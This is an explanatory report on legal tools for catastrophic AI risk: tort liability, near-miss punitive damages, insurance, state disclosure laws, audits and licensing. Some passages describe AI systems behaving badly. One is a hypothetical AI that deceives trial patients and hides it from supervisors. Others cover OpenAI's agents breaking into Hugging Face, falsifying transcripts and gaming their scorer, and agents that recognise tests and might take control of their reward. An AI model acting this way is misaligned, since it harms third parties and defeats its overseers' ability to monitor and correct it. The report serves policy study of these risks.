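Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, would make developers of advanced AI pay for the risks they impose on other people, including the risk of disasters that never happen. He would not ban the technology or send its developers to prison. He presents the idea in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish in 2027 under a new title. Tort law lets people sue over most wrongs other than broken contracts, from car accidents to medical mistakes.

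### Why ordinary damages fail

Courts normally award compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the injured person's losses. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil tells Filan that this cannot work in three situations. After human extinction, nobody could sue. A lesser disaster might leave survivors but no functioning courts. And a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated their families. Weil believes insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules, so such a policy would cover about a thousand deaths.

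Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, any further harm adds nothing to what the company pays. Suppose a company and its insurers could pay at most $1 trillion, and its new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $80 quadrillion (80,000 trillion), so the expected loss is $80 billion. Even if a court could still order payment, the company's expected bill would be only $1 million, and it would have no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. The directors' own lives would also be at stake, but Weil points out that they would not weigh their own deaths as heavily as the deaths of eight billion people.

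*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) favours regulation supplemented by lawsuits, because there is a limit to what a company can pay. It adds that judges sometimes restrict liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair. Weil thinks legislators or courts can fix the problem within tort law.

### Liability without carelessness

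Weil's first proposed change is strict liability. Under current law, someone injured by an AI system usually has to prove that the developer was negligent, and courts look at negligence narrowly. His *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. The court asks whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Similarly, a court might ask whether a developer ran the standard safety tests, but not whether anyone should have released a system that its makers did not understand.

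American law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, because they can cause serious harm even when people are careful. Weil would add training and deploying frontier AI to these activities. A company that must pay for every accident has a reason to look for precautions that nobody has yet invented, or to wait six months for better safety tools, whereas one that pays only for negligence can stop once it has done what its competitors do.

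### Damages for a near miss

Strict liability does not help if the company cannot pay. Weil would therefore make the company pay earlier, after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 in harm. The company did not want the system to behave this way, and it was lucky that the system misbehaved when the stakes were so small. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

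The patients would receive $10 million in compensation in total. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would get a further $20 million in punitive damages. Courts normally use punitive damages to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would use them to make the company pay a cost it would otherwise never pay.

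### The formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*:

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}$$

- *N* is the expected harm from the company's conduct that nobody could ever compensate, such as extinction.
- *C_P* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C_T* is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct.
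- *E_P* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, it equals 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, it equals 0.2.
- *E_A* is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

A patient whom the system deceived might therefore receive five times as much in damages as one who suffered the same loss from a calculation error. Deception is much closer to what a system would do to escape human control than a calculation error is.

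The formula becomes simpler if only one kind of accident is possible. Let *p* be its chance, *q* the chance of catastrophe, *H* the cost of the catastrophe and *D* the punitive damages. Then *N* is *q* × *H*, the expected compensable harm is *p* times the plaintiffs' actual loss, and the link between the two risks cancels out. What remains is

$$p \times D = q \times H.$$

The company's expected payment equals the expected harm. With the invented figures above, *q* is one in a million and *H* is $80 quadrillion, so the expected harm is $80 billion. If *p*, the chance of a warning accident, is 1%, the damages must be $8 trillion, which no company could pay. The required damages fall as warning accidents become more likely. If the company can expect several, *p* becomes the expected number of accidents.

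| Expected warning accidents | Punitive damages for each |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (a 1% chance of one) | $8 trillion |
| 0.1 | $800 billion |
| 1 | $80 billion |
| 8 | $10 billion |
| 100 | $800 million |

An ordinary insurance policy could cover the damages only if the company expected at least eight accidents. Weil's paper assumes that companies could insure up to $1 trillion, and at that limit an 8% chance of one accident would be enough.

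His clinical-trial example is more lenient than the formula, because the $2 billion isn't adjusted for how likely the accident was. If the patients had only a one in ten chance of being hurt, the company would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make the company bear the whole risk, the jury would have to award $20 billion.

Weil's rule of thumb is that if there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $10 billion, the ceiling is $10 trillion, or about a million deaths. Covering extinction would require eight million warning accidents per catastrophe. The method is therefore much better suited to disasters that humanity would survive than to extinction.

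The result also depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If *q* is 1% instead of one in a million, the expected harm is $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. No company could pay that even if a warning accident were certain. For people who believe such estimates, Weil's proposal amounts to a ban until developers can show that the risk has fallen.

### The insurer's veto

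Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, with the required amount rising as their models gain dangerous capabilities. A company that could not find an affordable policy or raise enough money to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy its system. This would give someone more cautious than an optimistic founder a say in deployment. The company would also start paying for the risk when it deployed the system rather than years later, after a trial.

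Compulsory insurance that covered only extinction would achieve nothing, because an insurer would never have to pay a claim. Punitive damages for near misses would expose insurers to claims they might have to pay. But some states, including New York and California, do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so their legislatures would have to change that rule too.

### The nuclear precedent

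The United States has required insurance for a potentially catastrophic technology before. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owners of nuclear power stations must carry insurance, but the law caps their liability. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's policy, every reactor owner must contribute. Together, the policies and contributions cover roughly $16 billion.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours a similar approach for a narrow set of AI catastrophes, with strict, limited and exclusive liability. "Exclusive" means only the developer pays, not its suppliers or customers, so victims know whom to sue. The limit makes the risk easier to insure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that frontier developers jointly own a non-profit insurer. It could raise more money through catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but cost them their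 capital if a specified disaster happens. If a disaster would still bankrupt the responsible company, the rest of the industry could cover the remaining claims, which would give rival companies a financial reason to watch one another.

Weil thinks a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophe. With a $16 billion cap, the company with the one-in-a-million risk of extinction would expect to pay $16,000 for an expected harm of $80 billion. He adds that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so their rules can make up for the weaker deterrent of capped liability. Nobody can yet write such rules for very capable AI. But a capped scheme could pay the victims of a disaster that killed a few hundred people, while under unlimited liability they could collect no more than the company's assets and insurance.

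### What lawmakers have taken up

Strict liability has attracted more support than near-miss damages. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, published a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own.

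The bill covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each of these developers that contributed to the model would be liable for the full amount, and could then recover a share from the others. A company that published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Contracts that shift the cost to customers would be void. But the bill includes neither near-miss damages nor compulsory insurance, so it leaves Weil's original problem unsolved, because a company would still pay only after a catastrophe and only as much as it had.

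*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Weil has also worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island. A Rhode Island bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), would make a developer liable, however careful it was, when its AI did something that would be negligence, a deliberate wrong or a crime if a human did it. The court would presume that the AI had the same state of mind as a person acting that way. This resembles Diamantis's proposal for corporate crime, but would lead to compensation rather than a conviction.

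Illinois has considered the opposite approach, in a bill that OpenAI supported, Anthropic opposed and Weil calls "pretty indefensible". A developer that had published its safety plans would be liable for a catastrophe only if it caused it intentionally or recklessly. Munis reports that the bill's threshold is 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, so a careless company could be liable if it killed 99 people but not if it killed 100.

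| Case | Rhode Island bill | Future of Life Institute's bill | Illinois bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents hack another company on their own initiative, despite everyone's precautions | Developer liable | Probably not covered, as the damage is too small | No protection for the developer, as the damage is too small |
| A terrorist uses a carefully tested model to kill 1,000 people | Not covered, because the user intended it | Developer liable | Developer protected |
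| An accident injures 50 people and could have killed millions | Compensation for the 50 at most | Not covered | No protection for the developer |

The intrusion at Hugging Face has since increased interest in liability. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that no precaution can fully remove the risk advanced AI poses to computer systems, which is the usual reason for strict liability. His rule might make both the company hosting a model and the model's user liable for the harm. Hugging Face could then recover its costs without showing what OpenAI should have done differently. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill in October that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A week earlier, senators from both parties had called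 for civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### Harm across borders

A state can pass a strict law and still be unable to collect damages. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives patients false information, local courts can deal with the company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Countries also differ on whose law applies and how much compensation an injury warrants.

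International nuclear conventions avoid much of this by making the plant's operator the only defendant and generally sending claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. An AI accident may not belong to any one country, since a company can train a model in one country and run it in a second for a user in a third. Tran also considers international compensation funds, but doubts that governments racing to build AI would agree to share its costs.

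Weil notes that foreign developers would still be liable if they injured people in a country with strict rules, but a judgment against them would be worth little if they had no assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Even those would not work well against a government that built the AI system itself, because states are generally immune from such lawsuits and their officials respond more to politics than to fines.

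### Can a jury price extinction?

Near-miss damages require a jury to estimate *q*. Weil suggests that for each route to catastrophe, evaluators estimate the chance that the system was capable of taking it and the chance that the system would take it if capable. If both chances are one in a thousand, that route contributes one in a million to the estimate. The jury should rely on what a reasonable developer would have known when it trained or deployed the system, not on what people learned later.

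Experts might easily disagree by a factor of 100, and the damages would differ by the same factor. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. But errors balance out only if companies can pay the highest awards as well as the lowest. He also argues that regulators need the same estimates and must make them earlier, with less information. This is true of a regulator deciding whether to allow a model at all. But a regulator that requires companies to monitor their agents can justify the rule by the ordinary break-ins it prevents, without estimating the risk of extinction.

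The US Constitution is a further obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be acceptable. In Weil's example, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation. The Court had upheld an award of 526 times the compensation in 1993, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused far more harm, which supports Weil's proposal. In 2007, however, it ruled that juries may not punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and near-miss damages would charge a company for a risk to everyone. Legislators could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but they cannot change these constitutional limits.

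### Catastrophe without a warning

Weil accepts that his method works badly if warning accidents are rare. The incidents of July 2026 suggest that today's systems produce such accidents, but more capable systems may produce fewer, particularly if they get better at recognising when people are watching.

Companies might also prevent the warnings without preventing the catastrophe, for example by training a system not to deceive patients without changing its other tendencies. In the online discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger and says it's why the formula gives so much weight to the link between the accident and the catastrophic risk. The formula also raises the damages for each accident as accidents become rarer, so the company should gain nothing by hiding the problem.

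That safeguard fails when damages exceed what the company can pay. Suppose it can pay at most $10 billion per accident. In the table above, reducing the expected accidents from eight to one should raise the damages per accident to $80 billion, but the company would still pay only $10 billion. Its expected bill would fall from $80 billion to $10 billion while the risk of extinction stayed the same.

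### What strict liability might discourage

Porcaro acknowledges that courts developed strict liability for physical dangers, such as flying debris, and would have to stretch it to cover stolen data. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that judges usually apply it to people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them, and not to activities that have become common. A legislature could override these limits, as the Future of Life Institute's bill is meant to do.

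Ramakrishnan's main objection would remain. A developer does not receive all the benefits of its model, so if it must pay for all the harm, it may withhold useful services. A model that explains safe doses of a common medicine will help many people and occasionally help someone harm themselves. Under strict liability, the developer might make the model refuse to answer. Weil would compensate for this with subsidies, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not lower the cost of giving that answer. The objection is weaker for a rule limited to catastrophic capabilities, though the boundary is hard to draw for skills that are both useful and dangerous, such as finding software flaws.

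Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability probably encourages less care than negligence when a company might go bankrupt. Suppose a company worth $1 billion could spend $8 million to reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It can lose at most $1 billion, so under strict liability the precaution would save it an expected $5 million (0.5% of $1 billion), which is less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so the same precaution would save it $10 million (1% of $1 billion). Negligence has this advantage only if a court knows which precaution to expect.

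A third worry is that any liability, like the recklessness standard in the Sanders bill, discourages developers from investigating risks. Weil's test reduces this problem by counting both what the company knew and what it should have known, and an insurer could require testing before selling a policy. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but let a case go to a jury without further proof of fault when a model behaves much as a human criminal would. He also wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

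### Why some prefer this to prison or a ban

Liability does not require legislators to decide which traits make a model too dangerous or which safeguard would control it. The companies know their systems best, and liability would give each of them a reason to use that knowledge to prevent harm. A ban on models that can hack treats well-protected and poorly protected models alike, whereas an insurer could charge more to cover the poorly protected ones. A wrong civil verdict also costs a company money but does not send an engineer to prison for years, as a wrong criminal verdict could.

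Weil argues that strict liability would slow development only when the expected harm approached the expected benefits, which is when society should want it to slow down. This is a good argument for harms that companies can pay for, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the next model has a 10% chance of killing everyone, because no payment would make that risk acceptable.

Time is also short, and Van der Merwe and his co-authors warn that a final judgment can take years or even decades. Weil answers that legislators could set liability rules in advance, since companies change their behaviour when they expect to be liable, not only when they lose in court. If accidents that could serve as warnings turn out to be unlikely, he would consider requiring a regulator's approval for new AI systems, as the United States does for new drugs.

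## Disclosure, audits and licences for frontier developers

The regulator's approval that Weil would consider is near the strict end of the range of duties for frontier developers. The mildest duty is to publish a safety plan. Stricter laws require companies to report serious incidents or allow independent audits of their conduct. Under a licensing system, a company would need permission to train or release a model, and the strictest proposal would refuse permission for a whole class of systems. As of December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws requiring safety plans and incident reports. Only Illinois has added a required annual audit, and none of the four requires approval in advance.

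### Safety plans that companies write themselves

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, it applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of using them inside the company. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

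New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. The governor of Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties are separate from the postponed rules for high-risk systems. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets out the provider's duties in more detail and requires every signatory to assess four risks, including loss of control.

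| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
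| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also require large developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

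The American fines are small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to receive one. California and New York had both considered larger fines. Late amendments to California's SB 53 cut the top fine from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's original RAISE Act allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It would also have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version has no such prohibition, so a company that discloses a danger and follows its own plan may still release the model.

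Whether a developer has broken the law can depend on how its plan is worded. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests. Because the law fines companies for breaking their own promises, they have a reason to promise less.

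### Catastrophe defined by crimes and loss of control

SB 53 and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define catastrophic risk in the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

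- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".
- It evades "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Loss of control, the central fear in Magata's article, is therefore already a term in American state law. Legislators did not have to accept the rest of his argument to adopt it, because the definition does not mention superintelligence. A fairly ordinary system would meet the definition if it escaped and did enough damage.

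The comparison with a human avoids the problem that an AI system cannot commit a crime, much as Diamantis's proposal does for companies. Some of the problem remains, because murder and theft depend on the offender's state of mind as well as on conduct. If an agent moved a billion dollars out of customers' accounts by mistake, a regulator would have to decide what the imaginary human had meant to do. The list includes cyberattacks without any comparison with a human, so that part is easier to apply.

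### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face intrusion?

California's was the only one of the three state laws in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. All three define a "critical safety incident" identically, so a similar case in 2027 would be classified the same way under the other two.

SB 53 would require a report only if the models counted as frontier models and the incident fit one of four categories. Whether a model counts depends on computing figures that developers rarely publish. The law encourages reports about smaller models but does not require them. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written soon after OpenAI's announcement, goes through the four categories.

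| Category | Does the intrusion fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, resulting in death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because the damage was far too small |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Possibly |

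The deception category also requires that the deception happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's test arguably met the first condition, because it was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, not deception or attacks on real companies. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company then knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

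The falsified transcripts that outside investigators later found make deception easier to establish, though the falsification was on a small scale.

The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to prove. Arnold and Llerena point out that the intrusion caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties. A prosecutor could answer that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack they recognised as unauthorised, and that OpenAI itself called the incident a warning shot. But most improvements in a model's abilities raise the risk somewhat, and the statute does not define how large an increase is "material". A careful company would probably have reported the intrusion, but there was a respectable legal argument for not doing so.

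Other readers of the law are more doubtful that it applied. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that the intrusion probably fell below the threshold of all three laws. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing in August, describes the duty as covering death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits the deception category, although it notes that the agents carried out 17,600 hacking actions in about four days.

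Even a compulsory report would have contained little, because California requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so the public would have had to wait for an anonymised annual summary.

The California attorney general could instead ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework. SB 53 requires the framework to cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Whether the unmonitored tests broke the law would depend on what OpenAI had promised about monitoring.

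#### The same question in Europe

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reports that lawyers and lawmakers are unsure how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a closed test.

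One of the two models OpenAI was testing had already been on sale, so the exemption is a weaker defence for that model than for the unreleased one. The intrusion would still have to be "serious". The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. It is debatable whether stolen credentials and copied code amount to serious harm to property. The code of practice supports a broader reading, because it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and mentions cyberattacks.

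LawAI, the institute where Arnold and Llerena work, is helping to publish a legal commentary on this part of the Act. LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, says many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". A duty to report seems more likely under EU law than under California's, but it isn't certain. The Commission could not yet impose fines in July.

European data-protection law is clearer on the narrower question of when a personal data breach must be reported. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains that a breach is reportable even if no human attacked anyone, because the definition depends on the failure of security. That duty falls mainly on the organisation holding the data, so if the agents had reached personal data, the victim of the attack would have had a clearer duty to report it than the company whose agents carried it out.

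### Reports that would tell a regulator something

Arnold and Llerena consider the reporting requirement in the state laws circular. A company must report only if it knows that a model was deceptive or that the risk has grown, but governments need reports to find this out. They would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or shows that safeguards have failed. The Hugging Face intrusion meets all three criteria.

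These rules would also shift attention from released models to the ones companies use internally. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. Internal models are usually more capable than those on sale and may run with fewer safeguards. If they also speed up a company's research, the gap between what the company knows and what its government knows could widen.

A useful report on the July intrusion would have explained how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how quickly OpenAI noticed and whether it had seen earlier signs. OpenAI and its outside investigators later answered many of these questions voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that says nothing. According to LawAI, Arnold called at an August event for mandatory reports and powers to investigate serious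 incidents, saying that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient".

Broader reporting duties would produce more paperwork, and an agency could miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine minor events in periodic, anonymised reports, and send only a short notice while dealing with an emergency. They would also let an agency adjust the list of reportable events as it learned which ones mattered. New York has already empowered its new office to consider additional reporting requirements, so the office could fix some of these problems without a new statute.

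A duty to report what a company finds can discourage it from looking. The states require a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, so a company that carries out fewer assessments has less to report. The company's framework must describe how it assesses those risks, but the statute doesn't set a minimum standard, which Arnold and Llerena would add.

The information must also reach someone who can act on it. New York expressly lets its office share summaries about internal use with other government bodies. California's statute lets officials share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but does not mention those summaries. California's emergency-services office might therefore receive a summary describing an unexpected jump in a model's ability to do AI research, but have no clear authority to send it to the federal government.

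### Auditors

The threat of lawsuits also discourages developers from investigating their own systems, which is why Ramakrishnan considers outside checks on their work "urgently required".

Illinois's audits are the first such checks to be compulsory in the United States. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

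The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that one chamber passed, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. But the company may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls and say whether it has substantially complied with the framework requirements.

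Such an audit might have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before July. The auditor would have reported it as a violation only if OpenAI had committed in its framework to monitoring such tests, though an auditor assessing internal controls might have mentioned it anyway. The audit does not establish whether the framework would keep a dangerous model under control.

The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Financial auditing works the same way, as it did when Arthur Andersen audited Enron. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on the industry. New York and Illinois already charge large developers a similar levy to cover the cost of administering their AI laws.

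### Permission before release

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid charges. The rule resembles a licence, but neither statute lets the state refuse a company because its model is dangerous.

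Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed going further in September 2025, when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced AI would have to comply with the programme to deploy a system, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. One day's fine would be more than two and a half times the annual maximum for a missing New York registration.

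A year later, a group of senators was negotiating a different approach. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators included the Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

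If the government has only a power to block, it must find a reason to stop a model, so a model with untested dangers goes ahead when the evidence is unclear. Licensing requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough, which means a harmless model may be delayed for lack of evidence. Licensing makes more sense if the possible harm is irreversible, but it also gives officials more scope to delay useful products and established companies more reason to lobby for requirements that newcomers can't meet.

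A rule that applies only at release would not have prevented the July intrusion, because OpenAI was still testing one of the models and had no plans to release it that week. To control unreleased models, a regulator would have to approve large training runs or internal use. It would need a much larger staff than a registration office has, and its inspectors would need access to a company's most valuable secrets.

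### Systems that no test could clear

Approval requires a test that a dangerous system would fail. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), the computer scientist Michael Cohen and four co-authors, including Kolt, argue that no such test may exist for long-term planning agents. These systems choose whatever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period.

If developers train such an agent by rewarding it for good work, a sufficiently capable one might find that it could get more reward by taking control of the reward itself and stopping humans from interfering. Testing would not reliably reveal this, because the agent may notice when it has no real opportunity to take control and behave well, and a test that gives it a real opportunity is itself dangerous. Cohen and his co-authors therefore propose that governments should not permit the building of sufficiently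 capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The incidents of 2026 support parts of this argument. Newer models are better at recognising tests, and the attempt by OpenAI's agents to fool their scorer was a crude version of taking control of a reward. But nothing suggests that the agents were planning beyond the end of the test. They also left a lot of evidence, which a more capable agent might not.

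This proposal is narrower than the Sanders bill's ban. It would not cover a system that answers hard scientific questions without pursuing goals of its own, even if that system knew more than any human. The boundary is still hard to draw. Companies want agents that can work for weeks without help, and each improvement brings those agents closer to the forbidden class. A regulator would have to decide what counts as "long-term" and "sufficiently capable". It could not rely on tests, so it would probably have to judge systems by how developers trained them and how much computing power they used.

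### Acting early, waiting, or preparing to act

Any of these duties could come too soon or too late. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general difficulty in 1980: a new technology is easiest to control when nobody yet knows its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, control has become expensive. For AI, the disagreement is partly about two lengths of time. Let *W* be the time between clear evidence of a danger and the danger itself, and *L* the time a government needs to pass a law and build an agency that can enforce it. Waiting for clear evidence is safe only if

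$$W > L.$$

Supporters of early rules think *W* may be very short. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Kolt argued that regulators were concentrating on the immediate harms of AI, such as biased lending software, and neglecting the "black swans" of the title, which are less likely disasters on the scale of a whole society. Companies do not pay for such widespread harm, so they have too little reason to prevent it. He compared the problem to pandemics, for which governments must prepare before they know which disease will arrive. *W* might be zero for the agents that Cohen and his co-authors describe, since a system that hides its intentions would give no clear warning.

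People who would rather wait to regulate expect a longer warning of any danger. If AI is a "normal technology", as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, it will spread slowly enough for governments to respond to problems as they appear. Legislating early also risks fixing a threshold or test that is soon out of date and hard to repeal.

*L* is easier to estimate, and it is long. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but its audits do not begin until January 2028, a year and a half later. Audits are also a modest duty compared with licensing.

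Winter and his colleague Charlie Bullock propose shortening *L*. In an essay that LawAI summarises, they call their approach "radical optionality". Governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they would need to respond to a wide range of developments. The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. AI could bring about a change as great as the industrial revolution within ten years.
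2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
3. A technology with such consequences for national security will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity to govern it will take years.

The fourth is the least controversial, and Winter and Bullock do not try to prove the first. Their approach suits incident reports and government testing, which are fairly cheap and would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. It is less complete as an emergency plan, because an agency with trained staff and legal powers still needs someone willing to use them, and officials may hesitate to stop a profitable product on ambiguous evidence. Being ready to act quickly does not help if *W* is zero.

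Another idea from LawAI is to pass a law now that takes effect when AI can do most of the compliance work. The working paper *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* calls this an automatability trigger. Its example is a ban on exporting models with certain risky abilities. The ban would begin a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system could identify such models, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each, for at most $10,000 per model.

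Such a trigger would keep costs down for small companies and commit opponents of regulation to accepting it later. But it depends on AI that can check dangerous models arriving no later than those models. Models that recognise tests make that less likely, because they might behave well for an automated examiner as well as a human one. The paper also acknowledges that a government hostile to regulation could delay the Secretary's finding. Setting a final date by which the law must take effect would reduce both problems.

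### Congress and the states

The dispute over federal pre-emption could determine how long the state laws last. Congress can override state law, and companies generally prefer one set of rules to fifty. In a December 2025 executive order, the White House tried to limit state AI laws through Department of Justice lawsuits and cuts in broadband funding, according to the IAPP. New York enacted the RAISE Act despite the order.

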